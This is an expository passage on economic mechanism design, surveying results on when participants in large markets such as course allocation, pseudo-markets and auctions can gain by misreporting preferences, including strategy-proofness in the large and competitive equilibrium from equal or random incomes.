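Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved the classic theorem on this question in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*. They showed that the utility a single person can gain by manipulating prices goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, if either the economy grows by replication or the sequence of economies converges to a limit at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous.

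The equilibrium price correspondence lists, for each economy, all the prices that clear it. It is continuous at an economy if, after a slight change in people's demands, every old equilibrium is close to a new one and vice versa. One report in a large economy changes the distribution of demands only slightly. If the correspondence is continuous there, the prices a participant can bring about by lying are close to prices that could arise from the truth, and at nearly unchanged prices she has little to gain from a bundle chosen using false preferences.

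A small gain from misreporting does not by itself mean that people will report almost honestly, since a large lie might also bring a small gain. Matthew Jackson's *Incentive compatibility and competitive allocations* (1992) shows that, under the same continuity condition, the distance between a person's true preferences and an optimal report also goes to zero. The Cobb-Douglas column shows this, as the best report moves from 0.583 to 0.749.

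He, Miralles and colleagues show that the pseudo-market becomes approximately truthful under a similar condition, applied to replicas. Their result is more directly relevant to CEEI than the many large-market theorems that assume people pay with real money.

Watt (2022) points out in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies* that none of these results gives a rate. An organiser with 200 participants cannot tell from them whether 200 is enough. The continuity condition is also hard to check, because it concerns how equilibrium prices behave rather than the preferences that produce them.

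### How the slope of demand sets the rate

Watt replaces continuity with a condition on demand. In a market for one good, it requires each buyer's demand to fall by at least some fixed amount *m* for every unit by which the price rises. With several goods, let *d* be what a buyer demands at prices *p*, and *d′* what she demands at prices *p′*. Her demand is strongly monotone if there is a number m > 0 such that

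(d′ − d) · (p − p′) ≥ m‖p − p′‖²

for all prices at which she buys anything. The left side multiplies the change in demand for each good by the change in its price, with the sign reversed, and adds up the results. The ordinary law of demand says only that this sum is not negative.

The argument from this condition to incentives has three steps.

1. A lie acts on the rest of the market like a change in supply. If a buyer's false report makes her take *δ* units less, the others have *δ* units more to absorb.
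2. With *N* active buyers, total demand responds to a price change at least *N* times as strongly as the minimum for one buyer. A price change of at most about δ/(mN) is therefore enough to absorb the difference.
3. The price change limits her gain, because she can save at most the amount she buys times the fall in price. The gain is thus at most proportional to 1/N.

For example, suppose *N* buyers each demand 2 − *p* units at price *p*, and the supply is *N*. If everyone reports honestly, the price is 1 and each buyer gets one unit, worth 1.5 to her, for a surplus of 0.5. A buyer who holds back *δ* units lowers the price to 1 − *δ*/(*N* − 1). Her best choice of *δ* is 1/(*N* + 1), which raises her surplus by 1/(2(*N*² − 1)). With ten buyers, the gain is about 1 percent of her surplus.

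This gain shrinks like 1/N², faster than the theorem guarantees, because holding back leaves her with less of the good. When goods are indivisible, a buyer who wants a single unit can understate its value and lose nothing, as long as she still gets it. If the buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one buyer can move the price only within a gap between neighbouring values, and this gap averages 1/N.

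Watt proves that price effects in replica economies shrink in proportion to 1/N at every level of supply if and only if total demand is strongly monotone. Another theorem covers markets whose participants are drawn independently at random from a population. It requires only the population's average demand to be strongly monotone, so an individual buyer's demand can still jump from one unit to none. The gain from misreporting is then at most of order 1/N^(1−ε), for any ε above zero, with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows.

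With indivisible goods, average demand satisfies the condition if the chance that a random buyer chooses differently at two prices grows at least in proportion to the distance between them. This means that some buyers must be close to switching at every price, and for every good. Watt shows that the condition can hold even when two goods are worth more together than separately, as happens with course schedules.

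The theorems assume that a person's utility is quasilinear, meaning the value of her bundle minus what she pays in real money, and that she can spend as much as she likes. CEEI meets neither assumption, but the argument about prices still applies in the Cobb-Douglas market. A person with weights a₁ and a₂ and a budget of 1 demands exactly what she would if she valued bundles at a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂ and paid real money. In both cases, her demand for good *j* is aⱼ/pⱼ, which falls steadily as the price rises. For CEEI with other preferences, the theorems explain what makes the gain shrink but do not guarantee a rate.

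A more recent theorem uses neither real money nor market prices. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, study lotteries over bundles of indivisible goods, such as a sequence of dormitory rooms over four years. Lotteries that respect every room's capacity on average may be impossible to carry out together. Suppose one student gets either room A or room B for all four years, with equal chances, while another alternates between the two. Each room has one occupant on average, but the two students will always be assigned the same room in some years.

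The organiser describes a reference economy in advance, with the share of each type of participant and the resources per person. She picks an efficient and envy-free allocation for that economy, and weights under which it maximises the weighted sum of utilities. When the real reports arrive, she maximises the same weighted sum and chooses the solution closest to the reference allocation. A participant can then gain at most C(e + 1/N) by misreporting, where *C* is a constant, *N* is the number of participants and *e* measures how far the reported economy is from the reference. This bound holds for any reports by the others that keep *e* small, not just on average. But if the organiser's forecast is wrong, *e* does not shrink as more people join, and the guarantee stops improving.

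### Markets in which one report keeps its power

A large number of participants does not by itself stop a single report from moving prices. In an example from Watt, *N* − 1 buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at 1. The last buyer demands 2 − *p* units at price *p*, and the supply is *N*. If everyone reports honestly, the price is 1, and the last buyer gets one unit and a surplus of 0.5.

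Suppose she claims instead that she wants just one unit and that it is worth almost nothing to her. There are enough units for everyone, so the market clears only at a price between zero and her reported value. She still gets her unit, and her surplus is now nearly 1.5, whether the market has ten people or ten million.

Below a price of 1, the other buyers' demand does not respond to the price. When the last buyer asks for slightly less, no one else buys more, so the price collapses. Postlewaite and Roberts's continuity condition fails for the same reason. In the limit, each person wants one unit and there is one unit per person, so every price between 0 and 1 clears the market. With slightly more supply, only a price of 0 clears it, and with slightly less, only a price of 1 does.

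Replicating Watt's market restores price-taking because it also copies the one flexible buyer. With *k* flexible buyers, each can lower the price by at most 1/(k − 1), since the others buy more as it falls. Price-taking therefore depends on how many people would respond to a price change, and that number can be much smaller than the number of participants.

The same problem can arise with artificial money. Suppose a popular house has *m* places, and 2*m* people want only that house. A quiet house has *k* places, and *k* − 1 people want only that one. A spare house has *m* places. One more person values the popular house at 10, the quiet one at 9 and the spare one at 0. Everyone has a budget of 1.

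Two sets of prices clear this pseudo-market:

- The quiet house costs 1 and the popular house costs 2. The last person then buys the quiet house for certain, and her utility is 9.
- The quiet house is free and the popular house costs slightly more than 2. She then spends her whole budget on nearly a half chance of the popular house and takes the quiet one otherwise, for an expected utility of almost 9.5.

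If the organiser's computer would choose the higher price for the quiet house, she can prevent it by reporting a value of 4 for that house. At a price of 1 she would then appear to prefer a half chance of the popular house, which would leave a place in the quiet house empty at a positive price. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the quiet house is free. Her gain of nearly 0.5 does not shrink as *k* and *m* grow, but it depends on the quiet house having exactly as many places as there are people who might fill them. With one more place, the house would be free whatever she reported.

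Incentives to misreport can also survive in a large market when reports affect something other than prices. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) designs a pseudo-market for dividing tasks among workers, such as foster-care cases among caseworkers. Agencies often want everyone to receive the same number of cases, so the mechanism cuts the budget of a worker who would get too many tasks at the current prices and raises the budget of one who would get too few.

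Suppose half the tasks are type X and half are type Y, and every worker prefers X. With fixed, equal budgets and the same number of tasks for everyone, each worker would get half of each type, however strong the preference. Highsmith's mechanism instead gives the X tasks to the workers who report the highest value of X relative to Y, and raises their budgets so that they can still afford a full load. A worker who values X at 1.1 and Y at 1 may rank low and get only Y. If she reports that X is worth three times as much as Y, she may rank near the top and get only X, a gain of 10 percent. Adding more workers does not remove this incentive, because she gains by changing her own budget rather than the prices.

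Highsmith proves a weaker guarantee for markets in which the numbers of workers and task types both grow, all tasks count equally towards the workload, and tastes are diverse enough. The chance that a given worker can gain more than any fixed amount by misreporting then goes to zero, because nearly everyone already gets almost only favourite tasks. Simulations measured an upper limit on the possible gain, which a worker may not be able to reach with any lie. As a share of the gap between a worker's best and worst balanced allocations, this limit fell from about 21 percent with 4 workers to 5 percent with 60. When tasks had unequal weights, the limit could exceed 50 percent and did not fall as the market grew.

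A participant may also grow with the market. If one organisation filed the reports of all *k* people whose favourite is good 1 in the replicated Cobb-Douglas market, it would face the original two-person problem and could raise their utility by 3.8 percent at any market size. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, proves a general version of this result for an equilibrium mechanism in which people trade bundles and can register under several false identities. Under regularity assumptions, the incentive to lie disappears in the limit exactly when each person's share of the identities goes to zero. Someone who keeps a fixed positive share can always find a profitable deviation.

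These results concern one person or organisation lying while the rest of the market is taken as given. According to Babaioff and colleagues, Jackson and Alejandro Manelli showed that, under some regularity conditions, allocations in large markets are still close to competitive ones when everyone acts strategically at once.

### The limit with infinitely many people

Economists call the limit of a growing market a continuum economy, in which no single participant has any weight. One report cannot change the distribution of reports, so it cannot change prices. CEEI is therefore exactly strategy-proof in this setting while remaining efficient and fair, although these properties conflict in finite markets.

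Many other rules are strategy-proof in a continuum too. *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond, 2004) restates Hammond's 1979 theorem that a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it lets each person choose her favourite bundle from a menu that does not depend on her own report. This menu consists of all the bundles she could get by reporting any type. Her report cannot change the menu, and strategy-proofness means that an honest report gets her the best bundle in it. Under CEEI, the menu contains every bundle that costs at most one budget, but another rule's menu might have higher unit prices for large quantities, or contain only two bundles.

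Also requiring efficiency and fairness narrows the choice to competitive markets with equal incomes, provided that tastes vary smoothly. Hammond's simplified version of a 1981 theorem by Paul Champsaur and Guy Laroque assumes that people's possible types form a connected, smooth family and that everyone gets some of each good. An allocation is then efficient and envy-free exactly when it is a competitive equilibrium without transfers of wealth between people. When everyone starts with an equal share of the goods, this equilibrium is a CEEI.

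Strategy-proofness can replace envy-freeness in this theorem. On the same kind of type family, a rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and anonymous (it ignores people's names) must also produce competitive equilibria without transfers. Hammond shows that if the range of tastes is wide enough, anonymity can be replaced by a guarantee that no one ends up worse off than at the start.

Efficiency requires everyone to face the same prices, so the proof only has to show that no type can have a larger budget than another. Suppose people's Cobb-Douglas weights on good 1 run from 1/4 to 3/4 in *n* equal steps. A person who took her neighbour's bundle would lose at most about 2/(3n²) of her utility because the goods would be in the wrong proportions for her. If the neighbour's budget were larger by more than that fraction, she would gain by reporting the neighbour's weights as her own. The budget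 differences over all *n* steps can therefore add up to no more than about 2/(3n). This bound goes to zero as the steps become finer, so all budgets must be equal.

The argument fails if there are gaps between types. Hammond gives an example with two types of people. The scholarly mainly want books, and the prodigal mainly want conspicuous consumption. The prodigal receive more wealth, but the scholarly don't envy them because the prodigal's bundle contains too few books.

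The two Cobb-Douglas types show how unequal incomes can be while people still report honestly. Suppose that half the people in a continuum have a weight of 3/4 on good 1, the other half have a weight of 1/4, and no other reports are possible. The organiser gives the first group budgets of 0.8 and the second group budgets of 1.2, which leads to prices of 0.9 and 1.1. A person in the first group has a utility of 0.482 and would get only 0.417 from a bundle meant for the second group, so she reports honestly. The allocation is efficient and envy-free, although the second group's budgets are 1.5 times as large as the first group's. That ratio could rise to 1.73 before anyone had a reason to lie.

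People can manipulate such a rule if they can trade afterwards. Two friends in the first group can agree that one of them will claim to belong to the second. Together they receive one unit of each good, and if they split both goods equally, each has a utility of 0.50 instead of 0.482. Hammond proves that a competitive equilibrium without transfers is immune to this kind of scheme by any finite group. Every bundle on the menu costs the same at market prices, so lying cannot raise the total value of the group's bundles.

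*Efficient Incentive Compatible Economies Are Perfectly Competitive* (Makowski, Ostroy and Segal, 1999) gives the broader principle in its title. Under perfect competition, no individual can influence prices. The replicated linear market comes close to this ideal from five copies onward, when it has only ten people, because the indifferent buyers absorb any change one person makes. In the Cobb-Douglas market, each person keeps some influence over prices at every finite size.

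### Exactly honest rules do not approach the limit

CEEI is efficient at every market size and approaches strategy-proofness as the market grows. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, explain why a large class of rules that are exactly strategy-proof at every size does not become efficient as more people join.

Jackson and Barbera's theorem on trading in fixed proportions applies to rules that are strategy-proof, anonymous, individually rational and non-bossy. The permitted proportions correspond to straight lines through the set of possible allocations. Larger markets can have more of these lines, but each additional person also adds dimensions to the set, so the lines never come close to filling it, and a typical efficient allocation is not near any of them.

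Córdoba and Hammond then give up both anonymity and exact strategy-proofness to construct a rule that does approach the competitive limit. The rule sets one participant aside as a "balancing agent" and divides the others into two groups of roughly equal size. Each group trades at prices computed from the other group's reports, so its members cannot improve their own prices by lying.

The two groups' trades will not match exactly, and the balancing agent absorbs the difference. To make a loss for this agent unlikely, the rule charges the others small fees that increase with the square of the amount traded. Each person's fee becomes negligible as the market grows, but together the fees leave the balancing agent with a surplus of every good.

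For almost all well-behaved populations, the probability that anyone can gain by lying when the others are honest goes to zero as the market grows. Everyone except the balancing agent ends up with nearly the competitive allocation. A lie would still pay for some unlucky draws of participants, and the paper suggests that no design can remove them all. It conjectures that when people may have any continuous preferences under which they want more of each good and like mixtures, no exactly strategy-proof rule can approach the competitive outcome while balancing supply and demand and leaving no one worse off than at the start.

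## Envy-freeness and strategy-proofness in the large

The lasting power over prices in the quiet-house example depends on an exact match between places and people, which is rare when many people report independently. Azevedo and Budish therefore judge incentives on average over what the others may report. They call this criterion strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) and prove that every envy-free rule meets it. A slightly weaker form of envy-freeness is also enough, so approximate CEEI, which has indivisible seats and unequal budgets, meets it too.

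### The definition

The definition assumes a finite set of possible types that stays the same as the market grows. Each type has a utility function with values between 0 and 1. The rule is anonymous, so a participant's outcome depends only on her own report and on how many people made each report.

Let *q* be a probability distribution over types that gives every type a positive chance. Economists say that such a distribution has full support. In a market of *n* people, the other *n* − 1 reports are independent draws from *q*. Let fₙ(r, q) be the lottery over outcomes that a participant faces when she reports *r* and does not yet know these draws. A rule is SP-L if, for every full-support *q* and every ε > 0, there is a market size n₀ from which onwards

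u(fₙ(t, q)) ≥ u(fₙ(r, q)) − ε

for every true type *t*, with utility function *u*, and every misreport *r*. The draws describe what the others report, so the condition also covers cases in which the others lie. The size n₀ may depend on *q* and on ε.

SP-L lies between two older standards of approximate honesty.

| Standard | How good honesty must be | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof | Optimal in markets of every size | Every possible list of the others' reports |
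| Approximately strategy-proof, ex post | Nearly optimal in large markets | Every possible list of the others' reports |
| SP-L | Nearly optimal in large markets | The average over independent draws, for every full-support distribution |
| Approximately Bayes-Nash incentive compatible | Nearly optimal in large markets | The average over draws from the true distribution, which everyone must know |

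An ex post standard takes the others' reports as fixed, even if no participant could have known them. SP-L is an interim standard, which assumes that a participant knows her own type and has some idea of how popular each good is. It requires honest reporting to be close to optimal for her in a large market, averaged over the reports others might make, even if she is wrong about their distribution. A Bayes-Nash standard also averages over those reports, but it guarantees that honesty is optimal only if her beliefs about the distribution are correct.

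A student can also be unsure about the distribution of the others' reports. Suppose she thinks that a new course will turn out either very popular or unpopular. From her point of view the others' reports are no longer independent, because one student's enthusiasm suggests that others will share it. But if the market is large enough, honesty is nearly optimal in both cases, so it is nearly optimal even when she doesn't know which case holds. Azevedo and Budish extend this argument to any finite number of possibilities.

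If finding a profitable lie takes a fixed amount of effort, that effort will exceed the gain once the market is large enough. The Wharton School, a business school that adopted approximate CEEI in 2013, told its students in a training manual, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

### A coincidence in an auction

A uniform-price auction sells many identical units at a single price, which is the highest price at which demand is at least as large as supply, or zero if demand falls short at every price. In an example from Azevedo and Budish, there are two units per bidder, and every bidder but one asks for two units at $100 each. The last bidder also values two units at $100 each. If she asks for both, the price is $100 and she gains nothing. If she asks for only one, supply exceeds demand, the price falls to zero, and she gains $100. This misreport gains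 her the same amount in a market of any size, so the auction is not approximately strategy-proof ex post.

The auction is still SP-L. Suppose that each of 100 other bidders asks for either one or three units at $100, with equal probability. Average demand still equals supply, but the last bidder now decides the price only if exactly 50 of the others ask for three units, which happens about 8 percent of the time. In another 46 percent of cases the price is zero whatever she does, and by asking for one unit she gives up a second free unit. On average, she therefore loses by understating her demand. With 10,000 other bidders, the chance that she decides the price falls to 0.8 percent.

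Uncertainty about the other bidders helps only if it affects the price. If each of them wants two units but values them at either $100 or $200, the last bidder can still push the price from $100 to zero. The full-support condition excludes this case because, under it, some bidders would be willing to buy at prices between zero and $100.

Most of the rules that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L, including the pseudo-market and approximate CEEI, fail the ex post standard in the same way.

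### Why envy-freeness is enough

Hammond showed in 1979 that envy-freeness implies strategy-proofness in a continuum economy, where a report changes only the reporter's own bundle. In a finite market, a report also changes the mix of reports, meaning the number of people who reported each type. The proof separates these two effects.

Let P(x | r) be the probability that the mix is *x* when a participant reports *r*. Let U(r, x) be her true utility from what the rule gives to someone who reported *r* in that mix. Her average gain from reporting *r* instead of her true type *t* is

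Σ P(x | r) U(r, x) − Σ P(x | t) U(t, x),

where the sums run over all possible mixes. Adding and subtracting Σ P(x | t) U(r, x) turns this into

Σ P(x | t) [U(r, x) − U(t, x)] + Σ [P(x | r) − P(x | t)] U(r, x).

1. The sum on the left holds the mix fixed. The difference in brackets is how much she would envy a person who reported *r*. Under an envy-free rule it is never positive.
2. There is one exception. If nobody in the mix reported *r*, there is nobody to envy, and envy-freeness places no limit on what she would get by reporting it. The probability that none of the others reports *r* is (1 − q(r))ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.
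3. The sum on the right is her gain from making some mixes more likely and others less likely. Since utility lies between 0 and 1, this gain cannot exceed the total probability that her report shifts from some mixes to others.
4. That probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The square root in the last step comes from the randomness of the other reports. Suppose there are two equally likely types, A and B, and 100 other people. The number of A reports among the others then has a standard deviation of 5. If the participant reports A instead of B, she shifts the distribution of the total number of A reports by one, which moves only 8 percent of the probability. With 10,000 other people, the standard deviation is 50 and the same change moves 0.8 percent, so making the market a hundred times as large reduces her influence by a factor of ten.

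With more types, the proof compares the probabilities of a given mix under the two reports. If x(r) is the share of all reports that name type *r*, then

P(x | r) / P(x | t) = [x(r)/q(r)] / [x(t)/q(t)].

In a large market each type's share is usually close to its expected value, with a typical deviation of order 1/√n, so this ratio is close to 1. The *Appendix to "Strategy-Proofness in the Large"* (Azevedo and Budish, 2018) treats deviations up to n^(−1/2+ε) as ordinary and shows that larger ones have a negligible probability. For an envy-free rule, the greatest average gain from misreporting is therefore at most

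C × n^(−1/2+ε)

for any ε > 0, where *C* depends on *q* and ε but not on *n*.

No substantially better rate can hold for all envy-free rules. Suppose a rule gives everyone the same one of two outcomes and picks the one that fewer people ask for. Nobody envies anyone because they all get the same outcome, but everyone has an incentive to lie. If 100 other people are equally likely to ask for either outcome, a lie makes a difference only when they split 50 to 50. The expected gain from lying is therefore 8 percent of the utility range, which is exactly the limit in step 3.

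This perverse voting rule also shows that SP-L can be a weak requirement. Azevedo and Budish note that every anonymous voting rule is SP-L, because everyone gets the same outcome and no single vote matters in a large electorate. They therefore define a strict version, which also requires that each type would do worse in the limit with at least one other report, for at least one distribution. CEEI satisfies the strict version if the types differ enough, because a participant who misreports can get the wrong bundle.

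For CEEI, the gain from misreporting can shrink much faster than the theorem guarantees. In the replicated Cobb-Douglas market, the gain fell in proportion to 1/k², where *k* is the number of copies. The theorem's slower rate requires no assumption about the slope of demand or the continuity of prices. It also holds however the organiser chooses among several sets of market-clearing prices, as long as the choice ignores people's names. With independent reports, the probability of the exact match that makes the quiet-house lie profitable falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

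### Random budgets and the fourth root

Under approximate CEEI, a student may envy someone with a larger budget, but not someone with a smaller one, because she could have bought that person's schedule herself. If budgets are random, they act as lottery numbers, and nobody envies a person with a worse number. Azevedo and Budish call this property envy-free but for tie-breaking (EF-TB). Random serial dictatorship, in which people pick in a random order, is also EF-TB.

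Envy under such a rule can be large after the lottery is drawn. But students report before the draw, so their incentives depend on average envy across all possible draws. The proof has to show that, by the tastes of type *t*, students who report *r* do not get much better outcomes on average than students who report *t*.

1. Divide the lottery numbers into *K* bands of equal width. By her own tastes, a type-*t* person does at least as well as any type-*r* person in the band below hers.
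2. On average, then, type-*r* people can be ahead by only about one band's worth of luck, plus any advantage from an uneven draw.
3. Suppose that the share of each type's members in every band is within 1/K² of 1/K. The average envy is then at most 3/K.
4. If there are *N* people of each type, chance moves these shares by about 1/√N. For the draw to be even enough, 1/K² must be at least of this order, so *K* can grow only about as fast as the fourth root of *N*.

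The greatest average gain under an EF-TB rule is therefore at most C × n^(−1/4+ε). Cutting this bound by a factor of ten takes about ten thousand times as many people. The fourth root comes from requiring the draw to be even in every band, so the true gain may shrink faster.

The theorem applies to approximate CEEI when the organiser draws the budgets at random and gives each student her best affordable schedule. Actual software may not meet these conditions. Budish and colleagues describe an earlier commercial version that found approximate prices, raised them until no course was overfull, and then gave students extra money in turn to buy the empty seats. Nobody has shown that this last stage is EF-TB or SP-L. Their own algorithm slightly adjusts budgets after students submit their reports, so they had to impose EF-TB as a separate constraint, which they later strengthened to contested envy-freeness.

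### Rules that even a price taker can manipulate

Some rules that are not strategy-proof let a participant gain from misreporting only if she can move prices, while others let her gain even if she takes prices as given. Azevedo and Budish show that strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) distinguishes these two kinds of rule, and that the standard rules for a given problem often include both.

| What people receive | Manipulable by a price taker | SP-L |
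|---|---|---|
| Identical units, for real money | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| One object each | Boston mechanism | Pseudo-market |
| A course schedule | Harvard Business School draft | Approximate CEEI |

In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they bid. If bids are in whole dollars and bids above $6 are sure to win, a bidder who values a unit at $10 should bid $7. She still gets the unit and pays $3 less than if she had bid $10, even if she cannot influence the price needed to win.

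The Boston mechanism, once common in school choice, fills places from students' first choices before their second choices, as Harvard's old housing lottery did. The *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) gives an example with two schools that each have places for one sixth of the students. Two thirds of the students list school A first and one third list school B first. Both schools fill up in the first round, so a student has a one-quarter chance of getting into A if she lists it first, and a one-half chance of getting into B if she lists B first. If she values A at 1, B at 0.6 and no place at 0, an honest list gives her an expected utility of 0.25, while listing B first gives her 0.3.

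Under the pseudo-market, this student could tell the truth. If each of the others wants only one of the schools and every student has a budget of 1, the prices are 4 for A and 2 for B. The computer would use her honest report to find the best lottery she can afford, a half chance of B, and buy it for her.

The Harvard Business School draft lets students pick one course at a time, in an order that reverses after each round. In an example from the same appendix, each of four courses has seats for two thirds of the students, and everyone takes two courses. Two thirds of the students list course A first, so it fills up in the first round. A student who likes B best and A second gets B and her third choice if she reports her preferences honestly. But only one third of the students take B in the first round, so she can list A first and still get B in the second round. Under approximate CEEI, she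 would not need to plan the order of her picks.

Students and parents often know roughly how popular each option is, which is all a person needs to profit from these lies. Azevedo and Budish report that people misreport under each of the manipulable rules they list, and that this harms efficiency or fairness. In government bond auctions, for example, studies found considerable underbidding when winners paid their own bids, but very little under uniform pricing, even with as few as 13 bidders. Azevedo and Budish describe the record of SP-L rules as positive but incomplete, so this comparison is better evidence against the manipulable rules than for any particular SP-L rule.

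Azevedo and Budish also show how to replace a manipulable rule with an SP-L one that has nearly the same outcomes. People report their true preferences, and a computer plays the old rule for them, using the strategies that would be in equilibrium for that mix of reports. In large markets this reproduces the old equilibrium outcomes, as long as those outcomes change continuously with people's beliefs. Applied to a one-round version of the Boston mechanism, the method produces a rule that closely resembles the pseudo-market. In the example, the pseudo-market prices of 4 and 2 are the inverses of the admission chances, 1/4 and 1/2.

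### How many participants the theorem needs

The theorem leaves the constant *C* unspecified, but the proof in the appendix gives some idea of its size. Suppose at least *N* people report each of two types under an EF-TB rule. For any whole number *K*, the average envy of one type towards the other before the lottery is at most

3/K + 12K × exp(−N/(2K⁴)).

Utility ranges from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 or more rules nothing out. Even with the best choice of *K*, the limit falls below 1 only when *N* reaches about 2,700. With a million people of each type, it is still 0.21. The formula therefore guarantees nothing for a school of 500 students, even if there are only two types with 250 students each.

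In course allocation there are far more than two types, because a full report ranks every possible schedule. Suppose a school offers four courses and each student takes two, so there are 6 schedules and 720 ways to rank them. If all rankings are equally likely, there is about a 50 percent chance that none of the other 499 students reports a particular ranking. In that case there is no student with that ranking to envy, so the first half of the proof does not limit what a student could gain by reporting it. With 50 courses and five per student, there are about 2.1 million schedules, and the number of possible rankings has about 12.5 million digits, so almost any misreport would be one that nobody else makes.

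Budish and colleagues object to relying on the theorem because they consider its convergence result meaningless until the number of students is doubly exponential in the number of courses. The number of schedules grows exponentially with the number of courses, and the number of rankings grows exponentially with the number of schedules. Several of the schools whose data they use have about 500 students and 50 or 125 classes.

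For such a school, the theorem puts no useful limit on the gain from misreporting, but the gain may still be small. Any gain must come from changing the prices or budgets that the computer calculates. In the Cobb-Douglas market, the gain was already tiny with 20 people.

Even in markets large enough for the theorem to apply, SP-L limits only average gains from misreporting. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025) note in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* that it does not ensure that honesty is a dominant strategy for any fixed share of participants.

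### Simpler reports and similar types

Schools ask students to rate individual courses rather than rank millions of schedules. Budish and colleagues describe a typical form with the ratings "favorite, great, good, fair", which a formula turns into utilities. A schedule's utility is then usually the sum of its courses' utilities, subject to rules about timetable clashes and required units. Fifty courses allow 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of ratings. The number of types now grows only singly exponentially with the number of courses, but it is still far larger than any student body. Even ten courses allow more than a million possible reports.

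A simpler form also prevents some students from reporting their preferences truthfully. A student who values two courses more together than separately cannot express this by rating each course on its own. SP-L applies only to students whose true type is among the possible reports, so she cannot use it to determine which available report is best.

Another approach counts similar types together. Azevedo and Budish call the finite list of types an important limitation in models of matching, and suggest extending SP-L to infinite sets where some types are close to one another. Kroer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Scalable Fair Division for 'At Most One' Preferences*, prove a result of this kind for a rule close to CEEI. Participants want at most one unit of each item and accept lotteries. The rule maximises the product of utilities, as CEEI does for linear utilities, but caps each person's share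 of each item at one unit.

The cap can create envy. In one of their examples, two people share two units of item 1 and one unit of item 2. Both value item 1 at 1, but item 2 is worth 1 to the first person and 100 to the second. Each gets a full unit of item 1, and the second person gets 99.5 percent of item 2, so the first person envies the second. Without the cap, the first person could have taken more of item 1 in return for getting less of item 2.

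This problem fades if everyone has enough near-twins, people with almost the same values. When a group of twins is larger than the supply of an item, at least one of them must hold less than the one-unit cap, and the same prices then approximately work for everyone. Kroer and Peysakhovich show that near-twins appear as the market grows if a fixed number of underlying traits determines how much people value each item. Under this condition, the rule is SP-L even with infinitely many types.

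A few shared interests may well explain much of what students want, so this condition is more realistic than having many students for each of 10³⁰ reports. But in its simplest form, the theorem requires every student to have more near-twins than there are units of any item, which means at least 91 if a course has 90 seats. The theorem also assumes that values add up across courses, and it gives no rate. For CEEI with a fixed number of goods, *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (Peysakhovich and Kroer, 2019) derives a rate in a randomly growing market, using the fact that prices there stay above a positive minimum.

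Azevedo and Budish accept that theory can rarely settle whether a market of, say, 1,000 people is large, because convergence is often slow or involves a large constant. One exception they mention is the double auction, where six buyers and six sellers are enough to bring the outcome within one percent of full efficiency if each trades a single unit and their values are uniformly distributed. For other markets, they suggest using data or computation to support the claim that the market is large.

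## Rules designed for stronger guarantees

SP-L allows a participant to gain a lot by lying when the other participants submit certain lists of reports, as long as such lists are rare. Several economists have designed rules with stronger guarantees, but each rule either gives up something that CEEI offers or requires extra information from the organiser.

### A promise for every list of reports

In *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, Liu and Pycia (2012) study markets in which each person receives one object and reports only a ranking. Rankings do not always show which of two lotteries a person prefers, so Liu and Pycia use stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every object, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that object or a better one. A person likes the dominating lottery at least as much for any numerical values of the objects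 that fit her ranking.

A rule is asymptotically strategy-proof if, for every η > 0, there is a market size from which onwards

P(*a* or better | truth) ≥ P(*a* or better | lie) − η

for every participant, every object *a*, every lie and every list of the others' reports. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, no lie can then raise anyone's expected utility by more than η. This is the approximate ex post standard, which the uniform-price auction fails, restated for rankings.

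Random serial dictatorship, in which people pick in a random order, meets the standard because it is exactly strategy-proof. However, it can be inefficient before the draw. Suppose two people rank four houses in the order A, B, C, D, two others rank them B, A, D, C, and each house has one place. A person in the first pair gets B only if the other member of her pair picks first and she picks second, which has probability 1/12. A person in the second pair gets A with the same probability. Both would be better off trading these chances.

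Liu and Pycia prove that such losses disappear in large markets. With many copies of each person and each house, A and B run out at almost the same point in the order, so hardly anyone picks while only one of them is left. The theorem covers any rule that randomly assigns people to the roles in an efficient deterministic rule, if a small fraction of participants cannot change another person's chances by much. Random serial dictatorship meets this condition if the supply of every object grows in proportion to the population.

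They also show that, under the same condition, a person in a large market has nearly the same chance of getting a given object under every rule that is symmetric, asymptotically efficient and asymptotically strategy-proof. An organiser who allocates single objects from rankings therefore has little to gain from inventing a new rule. The theorem does not cover the pseudo-market, which also uses information on how strongly people prefer one object to another. New rules also have more room to improve on random serial dictatorship when people want bundles.

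### Random incomes

Nguyen and colleagues propose competitive equilibrium from random incomes (CERI) for allocating bundles. CERI sets prices before budgets are drawn, whereas approximate CEEI draws budgets first. For each possible list of prices, the organiser averages what each participant would buy across the budgets she might draw. At the equilibrium prices, these averages add up to the supply. Such prices exist whenever the budget distributions are continuous.

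In the four-house example, suppose each budget is drawn uniformly between 1 and 1.2. The prices are then 1.1 for A and B and zero for C and D. Each person gets her favourite house with probability 1/2 and her third choice otherwise, and no two people can gain by trading chances. Approximate CEEI instead computes new prices for every draw of budgets. When each person wants only one object, this makes it identical to random serial dictatorship, so the wasteful 1/12 chances remain.

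Nguyen and colleagues prove that the CERI allocations are exactly the ordinally efficient ones, meaning that no other feasible set of lotteries dominates them for everyone. If all budgets have the same distribution, nobody envies another person's lottery, because the organiser buys each person the bundle she likes best at each budget. If the possible budgets are also close enough together, taking one good out of an envied bundle eliminates any envy that remains after the draw.

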